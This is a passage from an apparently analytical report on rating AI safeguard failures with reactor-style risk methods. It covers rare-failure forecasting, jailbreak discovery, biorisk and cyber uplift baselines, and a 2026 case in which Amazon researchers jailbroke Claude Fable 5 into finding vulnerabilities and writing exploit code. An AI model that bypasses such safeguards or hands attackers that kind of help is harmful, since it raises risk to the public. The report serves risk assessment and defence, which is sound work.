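Even an exact count of failed responses would not give the number of extra injuries. Several failures may occur in one person's conversation, and a failure can be anything from a clumsy reply to practical help with self-harm. Some people would come to harm whatever the chatbot wrote, and many would not be harmed by a bad answer. If 1 failed response in 10,000 caused an injury that would not otherwise have happened, there would be about 120 extra injuries that week. If 1 in a million did, there would be about one, and OpenAI's figures do not narrow that range.

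### Replaying real conversations

A developer could measure both failure rates directly by adapting the method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used to test new models before release. They cut off real conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. To rate a finding, the developer would run the same conversations through the model twice, once with the safeguard intact and once with it degraded. With 100,000 conversations in each state, the example above would produce about 4 failures with the safeguard intact and 11 with it degraded, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. A million conversations in each state would be enough to tell the two rates apart.

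Replaying the same conversations also prevents changes in how people use the model from affecting the comparison. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, although hateful output rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Comparing traffic before and after a fault could make a change in people's requests look like a change in the safeguard.

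The method's predictions were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates later observed in production. The worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay did not reproduce production conditions closely enough. Some of that error should cancel if both states run in the same replay environment. Outside auditors could try the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's private data.

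### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues acknowledge that a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million per message would probably not appear in a replay of a million conversations. At 18 billion messages a week, it would happen about 1,800 times a week. By the rule of three, finding no failures in a million is compatible with a rate of up to 3 per million, or 54,000 failures a week.

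The expected number of failures grows in proportion to use if the mix of conversations stays the same, but the chance of *at least one* failure levels off near 100 percent. If each message has a 1 in 10 million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5 percent after a million messages, 63 percent after 10 million, and practically 100 percent after 100 million. A rating based on this chance would make nearly every weakness in a large service look equally bad, so the expected number is the better measure.

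Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast failures too rare to occur in a test. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it gets a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it got one. A query that the model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in a million tries. They then looked at how much the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows.

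Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Here it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the next values are 2.67 and 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore get a harmful answer about 1 time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 60. In symbols, for an elicitation probability p that 1 query in n reaches or exceeds,

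log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p).

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 percent of the misuse cases. Forecasts from 1,000 queries of the chance of at least one harmful answer were typically wrong by a factor of about 20. An analyst who forecast the intact and degraded states separately could therefore miss a tenfold increase in that chance, unless both forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

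Real deployments would also require extrapolating much further, since the largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated had 500,000 queries. The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones and that users don't adapt to the model, though attackers do adapt.

Another approach is to make the rare failure more common and then correct the estimate to account for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered model. This method needs far fewer samples to estimate the risk of a given query, but evaluators still have to know which queries to test.

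*PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for generating realistic examples of rare behaviour, found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples the original model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy on those examples. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million answers, collecting the examples would take most of the computation.

### When risk grows faster or slower than use

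Misuse can grow faster than the number of users, because a bigger service has more people looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who find one may have no harmful plans but may share it with people who do. Suppose each searcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and that once found, it becomes public and keeps working for a year. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example, the jailbreak raises an attempt's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points.

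| Searchers | Attempts a year | Chance that someone finds the jailbreak | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 63% | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 500 | almost 100% | 1.5 |

The first tenfold increase in scale multiplies the risk by 66, and the second by 16. After that, discovery is almost certain and risk grows in proportion to attempts. The faster early growth matters for a forecast, but if the jailbreak is already public, the chance of discovery is 1 and scale affects risk only through the number of attempts.

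Risk can also grow more slowly than use, or not grow at all. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. That is 400 million more than in October 2025. But if the world has a fixed number of people able and willing to attempt a mass-casualty attack, and they all had access to ChatGPT already, the extra users add no attempts.

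If the worldwide pool of attempts is fixed, the attempt rate for one developer is the worldwide rate multiplied by the share of attempts that use its model. Market share is a poor guide to that share, because attackers look for a model that is capable and has safeguards that are easy to bypass. A small service with a capable model and weak safeguards could attract most of the attempts.

### The same flaw in every copy

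All running copies of a model have the same weights and usually the same classifiers, so they share the same flaws. The risk estimate does not need a common-cause correction for this. Such a correction applies when a shared defect can disable both a system and its backup, as when two generators have the same fault and the plant loses its spare. Copies of a chatbot do not back each other up, since a second copy does not block an answer that the first one let through. Extra copies serve more people, and the count of requests or attempts already includes those people, so adding the correction would count the same risk twice.

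Reactors share faults less often than copies of a model do. A preliminary review of the common-cause events in the NRC's database found that only about 10 percent involved similar components at different reactors. Because some neighbouring reactors can lend each other equipment such as diesel generators, the agency's risk models include common-cause failures across those reactors. In its handbook, the agency now instructs analysts to multiply the usual common-cause parameters by 0.1 for these failures until better estimates are available.

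A flaw in a model's weights affects every copy, so the equivalent factor is 1, but a configuration error can affect fewer copies. Anthropic's classifiers were off only on its contractor platforms, so the estimate should include only the requests and attempts that went through those platforms.

Copies with the same flaw do not all fail at once, because their output is partly random. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 percent, about 1 copy in 100 will give the harmful answer. This is little protection against a patient attacker, who has a 95 percent chance of getting that answer within 300 tries.

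### Per request, per model or per developer

The NRC counts risk per reactor. In its handbook's example of a finding at a two-reactor site, the analyst assesses each reactor separately. This can make a widespread problem look small. Suppose a defective part in all 95 US reactors raised each one's core-damage frequency by 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Every reactor would get a Green finding, but together they would have an expected 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ extra core-damage accidents a year, an increase that would be Yellow at a single reactor.

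An AI finding has no obvious equivalent of the reactor. Take the invented 30-day weakness, which led to about 0.012 extra successes, and suppose it affected four models from one developer with ChatGPT's 2025 traffic. If attackers divided themselves evenly among the four, the same finding could come out as any of these:

| Unit | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|
| Per request | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Per model | 0.003 |
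| Per developer | 0.012 |

The per-request figure is useful to engineers comparing two versions of a classifier, but it leaves out the scale of the deployment. Counting per model would let a developer reduce its ratings by dividing its traffic among more models. It is better to count per developer and group all the models and platforms affected by one fault into a single finding. This matches the NRC's rule that one deficiency with two degraded conditions is one finding.

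Adding up developers' figures can overstate the total risk to society. Suppose the 50 attempts a year are all the attempts in the world, and two developers' safeguards degrade in the same month. If the analyst assesses each safeguard as though the other were working, both estimates come to 0.012, because all the attackers would choose the weak model. The sum, 0.024, counts the same attempts twice. The true increase is still about 0.012, so an estimate for society has to model the two safeguards together.

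Counting per developer also makes the rating depend on the developer's size. If a service had a thousandth of ChatGPT's users, the same flaw would produce about a thousandth as many bad answers about suicide, and the service would rate three bands lower on a scale with tenfold bands like the NRC's. The lower rating is right if the scale measures harm to the public, but it is a poor measure of which company was more careless. The NRC mostly avoids this problem because power reactors don't differ in size by a factor of a thousand.

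### Attacks have no natural frequency

Nuclear plants have lost outside power often enough for the NRC to estimate how frequently it happens, and these outages don't depend on whether a backup generator is broken. Serious attacks, however, are few and secret, and people decide whether to attempt them partly by judging whether they will succeed. Any error in the experts' estimate of the attempt rate changes the result in proportion. If their range is 5 to 500 attempts a year, the estimate for the invented finding ranges from 0.0012 to 0.12 extra successes.

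A record without successful attacks narrows this range very little. Suppose no attempt succeeds in three years with the safeguard intact. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one success a year. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, that allows up to 1,000 attempts a year, twenty times the number assumed in the example.

We can compare two weaknesses without knowing the attempt rate if they concern the same model and the same kind of harm, and neither changes how many people try, because the rate then cancels. A 30-day weakness that adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success is worse than a 60-day weakness that adds 0.1 points, whether there are 5 attempts a year or 500.

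The NRC also has to consider deliberate attackers, and it rates physical-security findings without calculating ΔCDF. Under the NRC's draft *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process*, inspectors place many findings on a grid according to how likely an attacker would be to notice and exploit the weakness and how badly it would impair the plant's defences. A flaw in a written procedure counts as more exploitable than one guard's mistake, because an attacker can predict it. For mock attacks on a plant, the NRC assigns points according to how well the defence held, and the total determines the finding's colour. The NRC's stated reason for replacing several older methods is that they relied too much on judgement and gave inconsistent results that were hard to repeat. The draft does not discuss how often attacks occur.

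## The baseline from which the increase is measured

Testing can show how many times worse a safeguard has become, but that alone doesn't show how much harm the weakness added. Suppose attempts succeed k times as often with the degraded safeguard as with the intact one, and write B for the expected number of successes a year with the safeguard intact. Then

increase per year = kB − B = B × (k − 1).

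The extra successes from a finding equal B(k − 1) multiplied by the fraction of the year the weakness was exposed. In the invented example, k is 4 and B is 0.05, so a 30-day weakness adds 0.05 × 3 × 30/365 ≈ 0.012 extra successes.

A test of the safeguard can measure k but not B, which depends on how many people try to cause harm and how capable they are. The earlier hundredfold range, from 5 to 500 attempts a year, gives a B between 0.005 and 0.5 and an estimated increase between 0.0012 and 0.12. On a scale with tenfold bands like the NRC's, the same finding could fall in any of three neighbouring bands.

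### A ratio needs something to multiply

Real reactors have the same problem on a smaller scale. With its generator out, the toy plant's core-damage frequency rose fifteenfold, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. In an FAQ report on reactor risk, the NRC collected estimates for 61 US reactors, ranging from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A fifteenfold rise lasting 30 days would add 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ at the bottom of that range, which is White, and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at the top, which is Red.

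The ratio also has to match the baseline. Losing the generator made one accident sequence 29 times as frequent, but that sequence was only half of the toy plant's risk. If a share s of the baseline risk depends on the safeguard, and that share becomes k times as large, the total risk is multiplied by

K = 1 + s × (k − 1).

With s = 0.5 and k = 29, K is 15. Suppose an analyst finds that a jailbreak makes attackers four times as likely to succeed with one chatbot, and multiplies the world's total risk of biological attack by four. The analyst has assumed that s is 1, meaning every attacker uses that chatbot.

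Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift mainly by dividing people's performance with AI by their performance without it. This ratio has no units, so it can be compared across very different tasks. If people can't do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a warning that deserves the highest scrutiny.

A large ratio is a sensible reason for alarm, but it doesn't measure the size of the increase. If the chance of success goes from zero to one in a billion, the ratio is infinite but the change hardly matters. A fault that raises a $1 billion annual harm by 1 percent adds $10 million, while one that multiplies a $10,000 harm by 100 adds less than $1 million, so ranking the two faults by ratio would put them in the wrong order.

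### What a reactor analyst starts with

Reactor analysts have an agreed end state, core damage, which the NRC defines as fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material released could significantly affect public health if it escaped. Older studies set the threshold at different points between the first damage and a full melt, but this seldom changed the results much, because a full melt tends to follow the first damage quickly.

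Analysts of AI risk have no agreed end state, the harmful outcome whose probability they estimate. The state laws use thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage, forecasters ask about epidemics that kill 100,000 people, and cyber-risk modellers measure losses in dollars. A baseline estimated for one of these outcomes can't be used for another.

The analyst also has a model of the specific plant. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* (Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) documents one such model in unusual detail. For a single reactor at power, the model has more than forty fault trees and includes an entry for operators failing to line up a pump within 13 minutes of losing a cooling system. However, the study leaves out sabotage and terrorism, and an analyst of AI misuse has to model deliberate attacks.

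The model's inputs come from records of component failures. When the NRC compared the failure rates in plant models with operating experience, the two were generally consistent. The agency also has decades of records of accident precursors, which help analysts learn about accidents that haven't happened. Testers find plenty of jailbreaks, but a jailbreak is as informative as a reactor precursor only if someone can estimate how much closer it brought an attacker to causing harm.

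Before nuclear analysts had these records, they relied on expert judgement for the frequencies of initiating events. Later statistics showed that the experts' figures had been too high. AI risk analysts still lack such records and rely on judgement.

### Reactor baselines are uncertain too

Worldwide accident statistics put core-damage frequency between about 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, depending on which reactors and accidents are included. The US has had one such accident (Three Mile Island) in about 3,840 reactor-years, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The average from the plant models is 5 × 10⁻⁵, about one-sixth of the US figure.

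The NRC reasonably trusts the models more than the accident statistics, because the statistics don't account for differences between reactors or for what operators have fixed since the accidents. But the agency accepts that a large gap between the models' estimates and the statistics should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

The estimate for a single plant is also uncertain. In past studies, the 95th percentile of core-damage frequency was typically about ten or more times the 5th. That range reflects uncertain inputs but usually leaves out errors in the model's structure. The NRC warns readers to remember this when they see results with several significant digits.

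Some of these errors cancel in ΔCDF, as they did for the toy plant. Cancellation helps less in estimating AI risk, because any error in the attempt rate or the damage per success multiplies the whole difference.

The analyst also has to choose which single number should represent an uncertain baseline. The NRC gives the example of a plant whose core damage frequency probably lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ a year (the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution). The median is 1 × 10⁻⁵, but the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, because the high values pull it up. The main AI forecasts are medians, but expected harm is a mean, and using the median in the NRC's example would understate it by nearly two thirds.

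### Asking experts about epidemics

The largest survey of expert views on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated that chance if large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) had reached certain abilities.

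| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with mitigations | 0.4% |

The mitigations were closed weights and jailbreak protection for frontier models, and a requirement in major economies that DNA-synthesis companies screen customers and orders.

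The gap between the last two rows, 0.85 percentage points, reflects several measures, not only AI safeguards. Screening DNA orders would stop some attackers whatever a chatbot had told them, and closed weights help even if every classifier fails. This is the first reason it would be a mistake to assign a twelfth of the gap to a developer whose classifier failed for a month.

The gap also covers every frontier model. An analyst can't divide it by the number of developers or by market share, because attackers need only one capable model. A single developer's failure could bring back most of the risk that jailbreak protection removes if all the other models are well protected, but it might add almost nothing if another equally capable model is already unprotected.

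Finally, the gap is a difference between two medians, which can be far from the reduction a typical expert expects. Suppose one expert thinks the mitigations lower the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 percent, a second from 1.25 to 0.3 percent, and a third from 2 to 1.9 percent. The medians are 1.25 and 0.4 percent, so the gap is again 0.85 percentage points, yet two of the three experts think the mitigations remove only 0.1 points.

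The survey also shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5 percent, five times the baseline they had given.

### A trial in a real laboratory

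Forecasts like these depend on how much AI helps people who try to make a virus. Early studies could not settle this. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which students used chatbots to plan an attack. It had no baseline because there was no comparison group with only the internet. Later studies added one and found that AI gave little or no uplift, but they tested planning and access to information, not the laboratory work an attacker would still have to do.

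*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work directly. From June to August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions without human guidance. The novices worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading LLMs of the time, with safety classifiers switched off.

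Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Too few people succeeded to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

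The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that LLMs multiply success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with LLMs also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. However, a large effect is unlikely. If LLMs had raised success on the core tasks fivefold, about 25 people with LLMs would have completed those tasks.

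The trial says something useful about safeguards because the models ran without classifiers. A degraded safeguard can't help an attacker more than having no safeguard would, and an intact one shouldn't leave an attacker worse off than having no AI. In symbols,

k = P_deg / P_int ≤ P_free / P_none,

where P_free is the chance of success with an unprotected model and P_none the chance with no model. For this kind of laboratory work and these models, k is therefore probably below about 2.6, however badly the classifiers failed. (Refusal training may still have blocked some help, so the true ceiling could be somewhat higher.)

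That ceiling applies to mid-2025 models, and LLMs have become much more capable since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The novices had four hours of LLM training. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not measure how much LLMs help with buying materials or setting up.

LLM help appears to make a much larger difference in computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), LLMs raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The study describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about three and a half. With either figure, an analyst who took k from these tests would estimate a much larger increase in risk than one who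 took it from the laboratory.

### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the Active Site results. The median forecast was that 12 percent would finish without LLMs and 27 percent with them, so most of the panel expected far more uplift than the trial found. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. The experts behind the early reactor studies also made estimates that were too high.

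The panel also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, including outbreaks that start by accident. The median was 0.3 percent, close to the earlier survey's result, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, that range would correspond to between 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

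Most of the panel answered again after seeing the trial's results. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, with 26 people lowering their forecast, 30 leaving it unchanged and 9 raising it. The forecasts also moved closer together, but this is only weak evidence that the new ones are more accurate, because the participants had seen each other's answers as well as the results.

The most useful question for rating a safeguard was about a hypothetical repeat of the trial. If 25 percent of participants succeeded with LLMs and 5 percent without, the median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would correspond to roughly a doubling of the risk. If half of the participants succeeded, ten times the 5 percent rate, the median was 1.3 percent.

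Both answers fit the formula K = 1 + s × (k − 1) if s is about a third. On this reading, novices doing laboratory work account for about a third of the baseline risk, and the rest comes from accidents, states and skilled groups that a chatbot's help to novices doesn't affect. But these answers are medians from a survey, and the forecasters may have reasoned differently.

If the panel's estimate is right and a safeguard failure raises novices' success rate fivefold for 30 days, the extra risk is 0.4 percentage points × 30/365, or 0.033 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that is about 33 expected deaths. With the same proportional increase, the baselines at the two ends of the middle half of the panel's estimates give a range from about 0.5 to 110 expected deaths. The calculation also assumes that every novice who might cause an outbreak uses the affected model.

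The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. The first panel forecast that the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI could match the virologists. The second panel put the risk at 0.3 percent, although AI could already match them by then. The panels and questions differed, but the comparison suggests that forecasts about hypothetical abilities are a poor guide to what forecasters will think once those abilities exist.

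### Building a baseline from parts

Instead of asking for the total, analysts can estimate its parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per success.
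3. Estimate each of these without AI, from historical records and expert review.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing repeatedly from the experts' ranges, to get a distribution for the total.

The third step supplies the baseline. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers would catch gross errors, though he might have missed a figure that was wrong by a factor of two. The method has no real baseline for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, since they cannot happen without AI.

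*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected annual damage above its level without AI. Nine human experts provided the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers used an LLM playing five different experts.

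The LLM also made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 percent lower. After the simulation combined all the estimates, the increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

In the two scenarios without uplift, modeled risk fell when attackers used AI. This was partly because the LLM predicted that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. When a baseline has a long upper tail, trimming the tail lowers the mean, even if the most likely value stays the same. So some of the apparent fall in risk came from a mismatch in how the two estimates expressed uncertainty.

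The cyber baselines are estimated from limited data. Attackers publish little about their operations, and what they do reveal mostly concerns successes. Victims often keep quiet and can't report attacks they never noticed. For a new kind of attack, such as amateurs targeting the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts may be zero, in which case future attempts can't be forecast by multiplying the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures directly for decisions without further validation.

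Their models also leave out safeguards. They assume that attackers can get unrestricted help from AI, on the grounds that jailbreaks still work on frontier models. The researchers suggest that later versions could include the chance that an attacker gets such access. For a finding, an analyst could write A for that chance and use

incremental risk = exposure time × (A_deg − A_int) × (R_free − R_none),

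where R_free and R_none are the annual risks with unrestricted AI and with none. Suppose that a type of attack does $100 million of damage a year without AI and would do $150 million with unrestricted AI. If a fault raises attackers' chance of access from 20 to 80 percent for 30 days, it adds 30/365 × 0.6 × $50 million, or about $2.5 million.

In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, the baseline risk with no assistant cancels out when the analyst subtracts one uplift from another. It matters here because the experts estimate R_free by adjusting the baseline. If the true baseline were $10 million and AI still raised it by half, the finding would shrink to $250,000.

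### The parts or the total

Multiplying many small estimates might give a worse answer than asking experts for the total. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and using a single model hides that disagreement. A fixed model also leaves out how people react to attacks, since profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses lead companies to spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for both reactions.

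Murray and colleagues acknowledge some of this when they describe their method. They write that breaking a stage into specific routes will inevitably leave out some real ones. Experts who estimate separate pieces may also have different attacks in mind, in which case the product of their estimates corresponds to no coherent attack. For these reasons, they stop splitting a stage when further splitting would add more error than it removes.

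Splitting the estimate into narrow questions makes it easier to answer, and experts are more likely to understand the questions in the same way. If they estimate only the total, two people may give the same figure but have imagined entirely different attacks. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which a defender needs to know.

The case for splitting the estimate into parts is stronger for a safeguard finding. A cybersecurity expert may have a sense of the annual cost of ransomware, but nobody has a sense of how much harm one classifier's failure causes over 30 days. It is still worth asking experts for the baseline total directly, because this takes little effort and provides a check. If the parts multiply to $1 billion a year and the same experts put the total at $50 million, the analyst should find out why before rating anything. Reactor analysts can use accident statistics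 to check their plant models in a similar way.

### A baseline that moves

The baseline risk for nuclear reactors changes slowly. Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, the estimated chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States fell from about 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, because both the plants and the models used to estimate the risk improved.

The AI baseline can change within a few months because people can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards. Suppose the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three months in general ability and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Help that only a closed model can give today would then be available without safeguards within about seven months.

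As these models catch up, a jailbreak of a closed model adds less to what attackers can already do. In the earlier example of an invented assistant with 50 attempts a year, we now assume that attackers switch to whatever works best.

| State of open-weight models | Chance of success, safeguard intact | Chance of success, safeguard degraded | Expected successes a year, safeguard intact | Added by a year of degradation |
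|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Closer | 0.25% | 0.4% | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Level | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, the safeguard's failure adds no risk, yet the public faces four times the original risk. A small estimated increase may therefore mean only that the safeguard no longer reduces the risk. The developer's next model may be more capable, in which case a failure would add risk again.

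A safeguard can stay degraded for longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. If open-weight models trail by three to seven months in the relevant skills, by the end of a period that long they can do what the closed models could do at the start. Benchmark lags are only a rough guide, because an open-weight model may be further behind on one dangerous task than on the average test.

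A forecast of harm should include every tool attackers can get at the time, while a grade for the developer should leave out rivals' unprotected models, as suggested earlier. Either way, the analyst should give the baseline's date. Otherwise, someone who judges a March failure against December's baseline will underestimate the risk it added, because that baseline includes nine more months of other people's progress.

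### Ranking and bounding without a baseline

An analyst can rank two weaknesses without knowing B or the attempt rate if both concern the same harm and the same attackers. Each weakness gets a score of (k − 1) × exposure time. A weakness that makes success four times as likely for 10 days scores 3 × 10 = 30. One that makes it one and a half times as likely for 90 days scores 0.5 × 90 = 45, so the second weakness is worse. The score can't rank weaknesses that concern different harms, because a fourfold rise in the risk of phishing may matter far less than a 10 percent rise in the risk of an epidemic.

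An analyst can also turn the question round and ask how high the baseline would have to be for a finding to matter. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 extra successes. For the 30-day weakness with k = 4, the break-even baseline is

0.01 / (3 × 30/365) ≈ 0.04 successes a year.

Experts then have to judge only whether attacks of this kind would succeed more or less often than once in 25 years. Their estimates range from 0.005 to 0.5 a year, which spans that rate, so they still can't agree, but the analyst now knows which disagreement matters. For a three-hour outage of the same safeguard, the break-even baseline is nearly ten successful attacks a year. If everyone accepts that large-scale attacks are much rarer than that, the outage falls below the threshold without further work, provided that nobody was waiting with an attack ready.

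History usually gives only a loose upper limit on the baseline. If a certain kind of attack hasn't happened in thirty years, the rule of three implies only that its rate is probably below 10 percent a year. That limit is more than thirty times the median forecast for a human-caused epidemic. It is also based on a period when attackers didn't have today's AI.

An analyst who multiplies all the estimates together should report how uncertain the result is. Suppose the top of the range is 100 times the bottom for the attempt rate, and 10 times the bottom for the damage per success. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the ranges combine on a logarithmic scale as √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 170. If the same experts were too pessimistic or too optimistic about both, the factor could be as much as 1,000.

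With a 170-fold range centred on the invented 30-day finding of 1.2 expected deaths, the analyst should report "between about 0.1 and 16". The analyst should also report k and the exposure time separately, since testers may know both to within about a factor of two. Anyone who later finds a better baseline can then recalculate the result without repeating the tests.

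## Rating a jailbreak without a risk estimate

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew one of the world's most capable AI models after an order from the US government, which had learned of a weakness in the model's safeguards. The government issued the order three days after the release, before anyone had published an estimate of how much risk the weakness added. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that doesn't require such an estimate.

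### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

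On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

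Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies that the department had never used in this way. Some export-control experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models remotely and nobody exports them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

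The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again after evaluating "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the same risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about nineteen days.

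By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that government testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

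### What the jailbreak was worth to an attacker

Anthropic considered the weakness minor from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described a narrow technique that had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and objected on those grounds to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

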